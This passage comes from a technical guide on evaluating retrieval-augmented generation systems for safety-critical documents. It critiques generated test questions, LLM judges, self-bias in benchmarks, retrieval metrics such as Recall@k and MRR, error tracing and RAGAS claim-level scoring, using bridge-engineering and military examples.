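| Domain | Answerability, RAGalyst | Answerability, RAGAS | Faithfulness, RAGalyst | Faithfulness, RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military operations | 0.994 | 0.618 | 0.977 | 0.868 |
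| Cybersecurity | 0.974 | 0.306 | 0.991 | 0.797 |
| Bridge engineering | 0.990 | 0.473 | 0.988 | 0.839 |

By this measure, about seven in ten of the RAGAS cybersecurity questions could not be answered from their own source text. RAGalyst was slower than RAGAS, producing 0.88 questions a minute compared with 14.6 when each ran as a single process, and 7.0 compared with 33.8 when each ran 16 processes in parallel. At 0.88 questions a minute, 500 questions take nine and a half hours, which is short compared with the time experts need to read them.

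The filter partly explains the gap in quality. RAGalyst discards questions that fail the answerability check and RAGAS keeps them, so RAGalyst was bound to score higher on answerability. If an evaluator applied the same check to the RAGAS cybersecurity questions, about 4.5 of every 14.6 would pass. That might still be a faster way to get usable questions, depending on how long the check takes. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of using two models from the benefit of filtering.

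### The comparison with human-written questions

Gao and colleagues conclude that their generated questions outperform handcrafted benchmarks on every measure. On the COVID-19 articles, the expert-written questions scored 0.62 for answerability and the generated ones 0.99. Here too, only the generated set had passed through the answerability filter before scoring.

The low score may mean that the judge disagrees with the experts. Biomedical specialists marked the answers and a physician checked every pair, so it seems unlikely that 38 per cent of the expert questions had no answer in their articles. The judge gives a 0 whenever a question requires inference, and specialists infer routinely. The articles also average 6,118 tokens, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether the judge saw whole articles or only chunks. The judge's verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.70 on general-knowledge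 questions, so it could make many errors on biomedical text.

RepLiQA, the other human-written set in the comparison, scored 0.74, but about 21 per cent of its questions are deliberately unanswerable. The contractor gave the question writers only a summary of each document so that some questions would have no answer in the full text. If Gao and colleagues used the set as published, a perfect judge would have given it about 0.79.

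The relevance scores are no better as evidence. COVID-QA scored 0.40, and the questions generated from its articles scored 0.95. The experts' answers are extracts averaging 14 words, and it is hard to guess the question from them. RAGalyst's reference answer about the reconnaissance team repeats the condition in the question before adding that the team must return to the RP. This repetition makes the question easy to guess but does not make the answer a better reference.

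None of the three filters measures whether a question is realistic, difficult or important. A question about the date on a manual's cover could get full marks on all of them.

### Testing the filter itself

*AttackQA* (Krishna, 2024) shows how unreliable an untested filter can be. The dataset has 25,335 question-answer pairs based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques, tools and groups. A language model wrote both question and answer for 30 per cent of the pairs, and only the answer for another 50 per cent. Krishna counts the remaining 20 per cent as human, but a program produced them by filling names into templates, such as a question about which campaigns used a given technique.

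Krishna scored 400 pairs by hand and rejected nearly a third, for reasons such as an ambiguous question or an incomplete answer. In a held-out sample of 80 pairs, GPT-4o identified only 2 of the 26 bad ones, and Llama 3 70B identified none. After training on the other 320 pairs, Llama 3 70B had a precision of 84.2 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent, which is consistent with keeping 48 of the 54 good pairs and 9 of the 26 bad ones.

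The trained filter is much better, but about one in six of the pairs it kept in the sample was still bad. The published dataset may be worse, because the filter removed only 12 per cent of the pairs, cutting the total from 28,686 to 25,335. If a third of the original pairs were bad, as in the hand-scored sample, then at least a fifth of the published pairs are bad. The sample may have had a higher share of bad pairs than the full dataset, which would make this estimate too high.

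RAGalyst's judge is GPT-4o-mini without such training, and it uses different criteria, so the AttackQA figures don't apply to it directly. They still show why an evaluator should have experts mark a few hundred generated questions and count how many bad ones the filter accepts.

AttackQA's approach should also suit organisations with closed networks. Krishna generated the questions with Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on local hardware, and found that the 70B version did not do significantly better.

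### Questions that need several passages

Each RAGalyst question comes from one chunk, and Gao and colleagues chose a setting that requires little or no reasoning. Such a test can't measure whether a system correctly uses a 2025 inspection report that overrides one from 2019. The questions also stay close to the source's wording. The reconnaissance question reuses "enemy contact" from the training circular, which makes the right chunk easier to find, whereas a soldier might ask where to go "if we get bumped".

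The campaigns that used a given attack technique were spread over separate records, so Krishna used a program to write a new document listing them all. The question could then be answered from that document alone. Adding such summaries is a sensible improvement to a real system, but if the deployed collection lacks them, the test makes the system look better than it is.

Qian, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FAB-Bench*, generated questions that draw on several passages. Their collection on semiconductor manufacturing contains research papers, patents and industry standards, about 347 million tokens in all. They assembled the source text in three ways:

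- For a hidden fact, they surrounded the relevant chunk with chunks on unrelated subjects.
- For a question within one document, they combined chunks on different topics.
- For a question across documents, they took one chunk, found the most similar chunk in another document, and added distractors.

A language model then wrote questions about the combined text. Qian and colleagues kept 200 of the more than 1,300 candidates, including 90 cross-document questions.

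The cross-document questions were meant to require both sources, but the method does not ensure this. The two passages needed a cosine similarity of only 0.1, and the model could still write a question that one of them answers alone. An evaluator can test for this by removing each passage in turn and rerunning the answerability check. If the question is still answerable, it belongs with the single-passage questions.

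FAB-Bench also uses a list of 431 technical terms in seven categories, weighted from 1.1 for applications to 1.7 for performance parameters such as threshold voltage. The program counts these terms to estimate how technical a text is and makes the model's output less random for the most technical texts. There is little evidence that this helps. Experts rated 18 questions from each of five versions of the generator. Adapting the settings without changing the prompts lowered the accuracy rating from 4.67 to 4.33 out of 5 and the difficulty rating from 4.00 to 3.28. The version that also had better prompts scored a perfect 5 for accuracy, but Qian and colleagues did not try those prompts without the adaptive settings. A perfect score on 18 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to 15 per cent.

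A weighted list could be more useful for choosing what to ask about. The weights in FAB-Bench reflect the need for numerical precision. A bridge authority could give the highest weights to terms from its hazard analysis, such as "load limit" or "scour" (the washing away of soil around foundations), and sample more chunks that contain them. Random sampling gives a 500-page manual fifty times as many questions as a ten-page notice, even if the notice contains the order to close the bridge.

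### Models that answer their own questions

A language model might have an advantage over other models on questions it wrote. To check, Gao and colleagues had three models each write 500 military questions, then tested all three on each set. The table gives the answer correctness scores.

| Model answering | Questions by GPT-4o-mini | Questions by Gemini-2.5-flash | Questions by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
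| GPT-4o-mini | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.888 |

Only Qwen did best on its own questions, and Gao and colleagues found minimal evidence of bias. Comparing scores within a row, however, mixes bias with difficulty, and Qwen's questions were the easiest on average. A fairer comparison predicts each score from the model's average and the question set's average:

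$$\text{expected score}=\text{model average}+\text{set average}-\text{overall average}.$$

For correctness, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored 0.002 and 0.001 below this prediction on their own questions and Qwen scored 0.004 above it, so the conclusion holds up well. It is less clear for faithfulness, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both scored highest on their own questions, although the paper's text mentions only Gemini, and both exceeded the prediction by about 0.02.

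A buyer should also compare the models within each column. Qwen scores higher than Gemini on GPT-4o-mini's questions but lower on the other two sets. The differences are at most 0.024 and may well be due to chance, but a buyer with only one set would not have seen the ranking change.

Other work has found larger effects. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. Retrieval may reduce the effect in RAG systems because every model can read the source passage, though nobody has shown this. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes between bias from writing the test and bias from judging the answers, and warns that the two may compound when one model does both. In the RAGalyst experiment, GPT-4o-mini did both for one of the three question sets.

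A study of nuclear safety rules shows how hard such a bias is to rule out afterwards. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, used Gemini 3.0 Pro to write 220 questions and reference answers from an international safety standard, then tested four models on them. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest median BERTScore, and Gemini 3.0 Flash came second. Hwang and Lee attribute the result to Gemini's ability to interpret technical nuances, but a writing style shared with the reference answers could also explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.62, on citing the right clause, where style matters little. Hwang and Lee report no expert check of the 220 reference answers.

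The simplest precaution is to generate the questions with a model that is not among the candidates. If the leading candidates' scores are close, a second set of questions from another such model will show whether their order is stable.

### Expert review and kappa

Besides checking a generated question against its source chunk, expert reviewers should check whether a user would need the information, whether the document is still in force, whether the reference answer includes every condition, and whether another document gives a different answer. A model that has seen only one chunk cannot check the last point.

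In *MoRSE*, Simoni, Saracino and colleagues (2024) had two experts check the reference answers to cybersecurity questions. The test had 600 questions: 150 on general topics, 150 that required several documents, and 300 on individual CVE records. The experts, one with 12 years of experience and the other with 2, labelled answers correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82.

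If $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa values above 0.8 are commonly considered almost perfect agreement. Kappa was low (0.226) in He's study of building regulations because the two ratings agreed on 61 per cent of the questions, and chance alone would have produced about 49 per cent agreement.

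Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 questions and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If they each accepted 50 and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80. Most questions in a good test set are acceptable, so a low kappa may partly reflect how few bad ones there are. Evaluators should therefore publish the label counts as well.

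A high kappa shows that two people apply the labels in the same way. They can still both be wrong, for instance if both learned a procedure that has since changed. Kappa is also meaningful only if they worked separately, because an expert with two years of experience is likely to agree with a senior colleague's verdict after seeing it.

### Allocating 500 questions

Suppose a bridge authority wants a test of 500 questions. It first chooses the categories to cover and then fills each one, because random sampling would produce mostly easy questions about long documents. One reasonable division follows.

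| Document type | One passage | Several passages | Table or figure | Total | Linked to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection reports | 60 | 90 | 30 | 180 | 140 |
| Load-limit notices and amendments | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 90 |
| Design and assessment codes | 50 | 30 | 60 | 140 | 90 |
| Maintenance manuals | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 120 | 500 | 350 |

Half of the questions on inspection reports need several passages because staff have to compare successive reports. Codes get the most questions on tables and figures because many of their limits appear there. Seventy per cent of all questions concern a hazard, far more than in daily use, so the overall score will not predict the everyday error rate. Questions with no answer in the documents need a separate set.

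The authority could begin by collecting questions from its staff. If 50 people each supply as many as the Warsaw students did, it will have about 180, of which about 90 may have a usable source. Engineers could write another 110, mainly hazard questions that need several documents. A language model could supply the remaining 300, but it should generate about 450 drafts because Krishna rejected nearly a third of the hand-scored pairs. Staff could then reword some of these as they would type them in a hurry, so that "What is the maximum permitted vehicle weight on the bridge?" becomes "weight limit river bridge".

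An engineer other than the author checks all 350 hazard questions against the current documents. Checking only a sample is not enough, because if 2 per cent of the reference answers were wrong, a test with 300 hazard questions would contain about six wrong references, too many for a test meant to show that the system makes critical errors less than 1 per cent of the time. For the other 150 questions, the engineer checks a random 50, then the rest if more than one is faulty. A second engineer independently reviews 100 questions from both groups to measure agreement (kappa) and find unclear instructions. At 15 minutes to write a question and three to check one, this takes a little over 50 hours, plus the time to replace rejected questions.

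Developers receive 100 of the 500 questions, half of them about hazards, to tune the system. The other 400, including 300 about hazards, form a locked set for the final test. If the system makes no critical errors on those 300, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its critical error rate for hazard questions at 1 per cent, as long as the authority spreads the questions over enough bridges to keep them largely independent. All the questions about one bridge should go into the same set, or developers could fix a problem with its reports that the final test was meant to find.

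Someone outside the development team keeps the locked questions and a record of the document versions they came from. If a new inspection changes a load limit before the final test, that person corrects the reference answer or replaces the question.

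## Testing retrieval and tracing wrong answers to their cause

Once each test question has a gold passage, an evaluator can test the search before a language model writes any answers. A program simply records the gold passage's rank in the results, so the test is quick and needs neither an expert nor an LLM judge. It is also worth doing first, because a model that never receives the 2025 inspection report cannot reliably give the new load limit.

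### Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank

Recall@k is the share of questions for which the gold passage is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of how high the passage ranks. If there are $N$ questions and the gold passage for question $i$ has rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{\text{number of questions with } r_i\le k}{N},\qquad \text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

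Suppose the gold passages for five questions rank 1, 3, 2, 12 and 1. Four of them are in the first ten, so Recall@10 is 4/5, or 0.8. Recall@3 is also 0.8, and Recall@1 is 0.4. The mean reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1+\tfrac13+\tfrac12+\tfrac1{12}+1}{5}\approx 0.58.$$

Many programs look no further than the tenth result and count rank 12 as zero. This version, MRR@10, gives 0.57.

Recall@k is a more useful measure for safety than MRR, provided that k is the number of chunks that fit in the prompt. A gold passage loses half a point in MRR whether it drops from first place to second or from second place out of the results. If the prompt holds ten chunks, the first drop may make no difference to the answer, but the second removes the fact from the prompt. The air combat assistant MATE retrieves five chunks but has room for only three whole ones, so the measure to use is Recall@3.

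Both formulas assume one gold passage per question, but some questions need more. For example, a system needs two reports to say whether a bridge has deteriorated since its last inspection. Some programs give half a point for finding one of them, but a safety test should give no credit unless the system finds both.

### Eight embedding models on three collections

Gao and colleagues ran this test on their 500 generated questions in each domain, with eight embedding models and the first ten results.

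| Embedding model | Army, Recall@10 | Army, MRR@10 | Cybersecurity, Recall@10 | Cybersecurity, MRR@10 | Engineering, Recall@10 | Engineering, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.930 | 0.759 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.950 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.936 | 0.761 | 0.918 | 0.756 | 0.946 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.904 | 0.701 | 0.892 | 0.723 | 0.926 | 0.745 |
| bge-m3 | 0.912 | 0.694 | 0.904 | 0.726 | 0.924 | 0.754 |
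| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.888 | 0.673 | 0.870 | 0.649 | 0.900 | 0.739 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.860 | 0.606 | 0.874 | 0.660 | 0.878 | 0.653 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.864 | 0.601 | 0.866 | 0.662 | 0.872 | 0.641 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.846 | 0.582 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.880 | 0.668 |

Google's gemini-embedding-001 ranked third at the time on MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), a public leaderboard for embedding models, but here it had the lowest recall on the Army and cybersecurity questions and came sixth in engineering. The Qwen3 models also rank high on MTEB, and they did well in all three domains. MTEB is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but a buyer who picked a model from the top three based on rank alone could have ended up with the worst one for Army documents.

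The standard error shows which differences are large enough to matter. For a recall of $p$ on $n$ questions, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.011 when $p$ is 0.93 and $n$ is 500. On the Army questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.936 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.930, a difference of three questions. Even if the larger model found nothing that the smaller one missed, a three-to-none split would arise by chance one time in four. This evidence doesn't show that either model is better, so the smaller one is a sensible choice if it is cheaper to run. Gemini scored 0.846, which is 45 questions below the best Army score, and that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

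The recall figures don't support Gao and colleagues' further claim that OpenAI's two models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, perform much better in cybersecurity than in the other domains. Both models had slightly higher recall in engineering than in cybersecurity, and their recall in cybersecurity was higher than on the Army questions by only 0.002 for one model and 0.014 for the other. Both had their highest MRR in cybersecurity, but only by 0.021 and 0.007 over engineering. Gao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained these models on more cybersecurity text, which is a lot to infer from such small gaps.

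The five open models had higher recall than the three commercial ones, except that nomic-embed-text-v1 scored 0.004 lower than OpenAI's larger model in cybersecurity. This is a more useful result for closed networks because an organisation can run the open models on its own hardware.

All these scores are probably higher than the same models would get with real users, because the questions reuse the wording of their gold passages. Retrieval was much less successful when Thakur and colleagues tested it on programmers' questions from Stack Overflow. Even when they combined four search methods, the first 20 results supported only 55 to 75 per cent of the facts needed for an answer, depending on the topic. The collections and measures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a recall of 0.95 on generated questions does not guarantee the same recall in service.

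### When a correct retrieval counts as a miss

The chunks in the RAGalyst test hold up to 800 tokens, and each shares 400 with the next, so nearly every sentence in a long document appears in two chunks.

Suppose a load limit appears at token 600 of an inspection report, which places it in both chunk A (tokens 1 to 800) and chunk B (tokens 401 to 1,200). A model wrote the test question from chunk A, so A is the gold passage. If the search ranks B first and A eleventh, the language model receives the limit and can answer correctly, but Recall@10 records a miss. If B ranks first and A second, Recall@10 is unaffected, but the question's reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues' scores may be too low for this reason, and the error may differ between embedding models. *SEARA* (2025) describes the same problem in comparisons between systems that split documents at different points.

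Several recent papers score the retrieved text instead of the chunk's identity, but their rules don't all solve the problem. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) counts a chunk as relevant if it covers at least half of the gold text, or if at least 80 per cent of the chunk lies inside that text. With chunk A as the gold text, B covers about half, so it passes or fails by a few characters, regardless of where the load limit appears. *ORDER* (2026) gives full credit to a chunk that contains the whole gold text, partial credit to one that lies wholly inside it, and no credit otherwise. Chunk B does neither, so it would still score zero.

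Both rules work much better if the gold text is the sentence with the answer rather than the chunk around it. For safety-critical questions, the evaluator should also require the whole sentence and any conditions that apply to it, because part of a sentence may leave out a word like "not" that reverses its meaning.

Scoring can also be too generous. *WinSyn* (2026) uses a prompt that tells its LLM judge to accept any chunk with information from the gold document, so a paragraph about paintwork from the right inspection report could pass. Searching the retrieved chunks for the answer text can also produce false matches. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, notes that short answers such as "5,000" occur in many unrelated chunks. Similarly, a chunk containing "12 tonnes" may give the limit of a different bridge.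 *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) includes an audit of the team's own earlier results, which the team now treats as invalid. Their program had accepted any chunk that contained the first 60 characters of a gold string, and several gold strings were common words that matched a large fraction of the chunks.

Another difficulty is that two manuals may state the same rule. Thakur and colleagues handle this by counting every document that supports a needed fact. They used GPT-4o to label the documents. When an expert checked 60 of the pairs it had marked as relevant, 16.6 per cent were not. Evaluators who use this method should have people check the labels for hazard questions.

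Ten chunks of 800 tokens hold four times as much text as ten chunks of 200, so comparisons between chunk sizes also need to account for the amount of text retrieved. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* does this by measuring how much of the gold text the search returns within a fixed budget of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

Overlap between chunks may not be worth adding. In tests on chemistry documents, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that it generally had a neutral to negative effect on retrieval. But splitting text without overlap can separate a rule from its condition, so a bridge authority should test both on its own questions.

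### Questions without the specialist term

A new officer may not know the manual's word for something, and an experienced one may use slang. *STELLA* (Kim, 2026) measures how much this affects the search, using 500 passages from NASA technical reports. For each passage, GPT-5 wrote one question that contains its specialist terms and another that replaces them with descriptions. For example, "propellant" might become "a chemical that is burned to propel a rocket".

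The score is nDCG@10. With one gold passage per question, it equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if the gold passage's rank $r$ is ten or better, and zero otherwise. The score is 1 if the gold passage ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second and 0.29 if it ranks tenth.

| Search method | Question uses the terms | Question describes them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.773 | 0.545 | 0.228 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.106 |
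| Arctic-Embed-2.0-L | 0.785 | 0.558 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.779 | 0.608 | 0.171 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.764 | 0.492 | 0.272 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.183 |
| mGTE | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.220 |
| mE5-instruct | 0.591 | 0.361 | 0.230 |

BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s, matches words without representing their meaning and gives more weight to rare ones. When the question contained the right terms, it beat four of the seven embedding models, and only Llama-Embed-Nemotron was clearly better. Keyword search is a natural choice for CVE numbers and clause numbers, because the user usually has the exact string.

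Every method did worse when the terms were missing. BGE-M3 declined the most, even more than keyword search. It did well in the RAGalyst test, where the questions repeat the source's vocabulary, so its recall of 0.904 to 0.924 there may not hold when staff ask about "the river washing the ground away" and the manual calls it scour. A bridge authority can check this with little effort by writing a second version of each hazard question without the technical term and comparing recall on the two versions.

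Kim concludes that practical systems should combine keywords with embeddings, but did not test a combination. Other evidence is mixed. Thakur and colleagues combined BM25 with three embedding models, and the combination beat each of the four alone in nearly every comparison. On the Warsaw students' questions, however, combined search did no better than embeddings alone. STELLA's questions also have limitations. GPT-5 wrote all of them, each has its answer in a single passage, and Kim excluded tables and figures, which contain many of the limits that engineers look up.

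### How many chunks to give the model

Retrieving more chunks never lowers recall, but the extra text may make the language model's answers worse. Gao and colleagues gave Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, one to ten chunks and scored the correctness of its answers from 0 to 1.

| Chunks | Army | Cybersecurity | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.792 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.812 |
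| 3 | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.817 |
| 6 | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| 8 | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| 9 | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

The best number of chunks was four or five for the Army questions, two for cybersecurity and five for engineering. Gao and colleagues take this as a reason to tune the number for each domain, but the differences are too small to support that. They do not report how much scores vary between answers. If the standard deviation is 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.009, and the gap between two and four chunks on the Army questions is 0.012. Even if several of the ten settings were equally good, a different one would probably score highest in each domain by chance. Using four chunks everywhere would have lowered a domain's average score by at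 most 0.008.

The evidence is stronger that this model did worse at both ends of the range. In all three domains, it scored 0.024 to 0.030 below the best setting with one chunk and 0.028 to 0.031 below it with ten.

Muthyam found a sharper decline with an older and smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, on 500 questions from a public reading test. Using five chunks instead of two raised the share of prompts that contained the answer from 69.9 to 79.6 per cent. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 45.5 per cent with two chunks to 48.1 with three, then fell to 36.7 with five. Distraction may not fully explain the decline. The set-up cut off input beyond 512 tokens, and the prompt put the question after the chunks, so a long context could have caused part of the question to be cut off.

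Larger models can behave differently. Barnett and colleagues got more accurate answers from their university tutoring system when they increased its context from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Qian and colleagues tested four models with contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that some kept improving while others levelled off early. The right number of chunks therefore depends at least partly on the language model, and the team should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

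### Tracing a wrong answer

When an answer is wrong, the evaluator needs to know which part of the system to repair. Scores for the finished answer seldom identify that part. Qian and colleagues list both missing retrieval and shallow generation as causes of a low completeness score. Tracing the needed fact through the system to the first place where it gets lost is more reliable. Barnett and colleagues' seven failure points fit into five checks.

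| Check | Where to look | Failure point if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact in the collection? | The documents, then the index | Missing content |
| Did the search return it? | The ranked results | Missed the top-ranked documents |
| Did it reach the prompt? | The exact text sent to the model | Not in context |
| Did the model use it? | The answer, and reruns with fewer chunks | Not extracted |
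| Did the model state it correctly and fully? | The answer beside the source sentence | Wrong format, incorrect specificity or incomplete |

The first check is whether any document contains the fact and, if so, whether the index does too. If no document contains it, the system should have abstained, but if the indexing program discarded it, someone has to correct the program. Muthyam's program discarded very short chunks, a common way of removing page numbers and other scraps. This made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable before any search took place when chunks had at most 80 tokens, but only three with chunks of 140 tokens.

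The evaluator also has to decide exactly what the needed fact is, because a retrieval failure can look like the language model's error when the fact is split across chunks. Suppose the system tells a reconnaissance team to return to the rally point, but the rule says "RP", which the legend defines as "release point". The rule ranked second in the search and reached the prompt. The legend is in another chunk, which ranked fourteenth and did not reach the prompt. The failure was in retrieval because the answer needed both chunks.

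If the prompt contained all the necessary information but the answer was wrong, the evaluator can run the question again with only the gold passage. A correct answer suggests that the other chunks distracted the model. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble with the passage itself. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such experiments, in which the user removes or swaps chunks and sees how the answer changes. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so it is best to run each version several times.

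Tracing can reveal differences that don't show up in average scores. In one of Tian and colleagues' case studies, an expert compared chunks with and without overlap and found nearly identical accuracy. But without overlap, the first search found more of the evidence and often ranked it too low to reach the prompt. The expert then added a reranker, which accuracy alone would have given no reason to try.

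Their tool assigns causes automatically, but it counts retrieval as successful if the system found at least 70 per cent of the gold sentences, which is too lenient for safety work. If a safety rule has four sentences and the system misses the one that says "only in dry conditions", the tool would look for the fault in the language model, even though the model never received that condition. The threshold should be 100 per cent for critical questions.

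Automatic tracing is also unreliable in other ways. Leung and colleagues compared their classifier with people on 377 wrong answers, and the two agreed on the faulty stage in 57.8 per cent of them. The classifier attributed 122 errors to the language model, while people attributed 93 to it. A team that trusted the classifier might therefore buy a better language model when it needed to improve its search.

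Tracing errors is harder still when a system searches several times and uses each result to decide what to look for next. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted errors at known steps and checked whether different methods could find them. A method that looked for the first step with missing evidence was right 91 per cent of the time when the error was in the first step. It never found errors in the second or third step, because it blamed the first step for 96 per cent of all failures. When the researchers corrupted the text retrieved at the second step, an LLM judge located the error in 49 per cent of 51 failed runs. Repairing one step at a time and rerunning the system located it in 59 per cent, which was not significantly better. Teams with such systems should test a tracing tool on planted errors before they rely on it.

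Stopping at the first failure can also leave later ones undiscovered. After tracing their errors, Leung and colleagues changed how they split the documents and passed more chunks to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but the number their classifier labeled as containing fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. The classifier's labels for error types are rough, so the increase may not be real. It is still a good reason to trace errors again after every repair and to look at each type separately.

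### What the failure counts hide

Gao and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the faults in 1,500 answers by GPT-4o-mini, 500 from each domain. Barnett and colleagues' list has no separate entries for invented facts or for answers that contradict the retrieved text, so Gao's team added categories to it from a list of language-model errors. An answer could have several faults.

| Fault | All | Army | Cybersecurity | Engineering |
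|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-specificity (more detail than the reference) | 71.3% | 58.4% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| Not extracted | 13.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Under-specificity | 10.1% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Context inconsistency (conflict with the retrieved text) | 8.3% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Factual fabrication | 6.1% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | 5.7% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
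| Factual contradiction | 3.9% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

The team left out two types of failure, missing content and incomplete answers, because every question had a source passage and none had several parts. A real collection would produce both types.

Over-specificity is the most common fault, but it is often not an error, because a correct answer that adds a true condition counts as over-specific. Fabrication is about a twelfth as common, but an invented load limit can cause a bridge to collapse.

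A single correctness score adds these together. Suppose an answer loses 0.15 points for extra detail and 0.5 for a fabrication. Extra detail then lowers the average by about 0.11 and fabrication by about 0.03. A developer who tells the model to answer in one sentence might reduce over-specificity from 71 to 20 per cent, which adds almost 0.08 to the average. If fabrications doubled at the same time, the average would lose only 0.03, so the developer would still see a better score. The penalties here are assumptions, but the result will be similar whenever a small penalty applies to most answers and a larger one to very few.

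The same effect may distort comparisons between models. In the RAGalyst tests, nine language models had average correctness scores ranging from 0.80 to 0.87 on the Army questions. Differences in how much the models write could explain part of that range. Gao and colleagues sorted the faults of only one model, so their results can't show how large that part is.

It is better to report the faults separately, and to grade fabrications and contradictions by the harm they could do. Extra detail should be checked separately against the documents and counted as fabrication if they don't support it. Supported detail takes the reader some extra time at most.

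The counts depend on GPT-5's verdicts, which Gao and colleagues checked on only 30 answers, ten per domain. They found that GPT-5 had identified all the correct reasons. By the rule of three, 30 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 10 per cent, which is higher than the reported fabrication rate. At the reported fabrication rate, a random sample of 30 answers would contain only about two fabrications, so the check provides very little evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises them.

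A larger check need not take long. GPT-5 marked 92 answers as fabricated and 59 as factually contradictory, for a total of at most 151 different answers. At two minutes each, an expert could read them all in about five hours. This would reveal false alarms but not the fabrications GPT-5 missed, so the expert would also need to read a random sample of the other answers.

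## Scoring answers claim by claim against references and sources

Sorting faults by type helps a developer decide what to repair, but evaluators also need to judge each answer. They can have an LLM judge give the whole answer a single score, as RAGalyst does for correctness, or they can split the answer into short statements, called claims, and check whether a source or reference supports each one.

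Suppose a maintenance crew asks how to replace the bolts of a bridge bearing, the part the deck rests on. The manual makes six points. The crew must support the deck on jacks before loosening any bolt, fit new bolts, clean the threads, tighten in a cross pattern, do so in two stages, and finish at a torque (turning force) of 210 newton metres (N·m). The system answers: "Fit new bolts and clean the threads. Tighten in a cross pattern, in two stages, to a final torque of 410 N·m."

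Four of the five claims are right, but the torque is almost double the correct value and could snap the bolts. The answer also omits the jacks, so a crew that follows it may loosen the bolts while the bearing still carries the deck. A judge marking out of ten might well give this answer a 7, because most of it is correct and clearly written. An engineer who saw only the 7 would not know whether the answer contained a wrong torque or was just badly worded.

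*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) compared claim-by-claim scoring with two other methods on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question once with a Wikipedia page and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. Claim-by-claim scoring agreed with their choice 95 per cent of the time. Giving each answer a single score from 0 to 10 agreed 72 per cent of the time, and asking the model directly which answer was better agreed 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

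The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. When both answers got the same score out of ten, the program picked one at random, and a coarse scale produces many ties. The judge was also GPT-3.5, and a current model may do much better with a single score. But a list of claims is still useful in practice because an engineer can see which statement to check.

### The RAGAS scores

The paper by Es and colleagues introduced RAGAS (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment). To measure faithfulness, a language model first reads the question and answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt gives the model the retrieved text and the statements, and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no for each one. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the set of those the model found to be supported,

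$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

If no retrieved passage mentions 410 N·m, the bolt answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. The missing warning doesn't lower the score, because the method only checks what the answer contains. Deleting the torque would raise the score to 1. Adding five harmless facts from the manual would raise it to 9/10 with the wrong torque still in place.

Answer relevance works backwards. The model sees only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then compares each of these, $q_i$, with the real question $q$:

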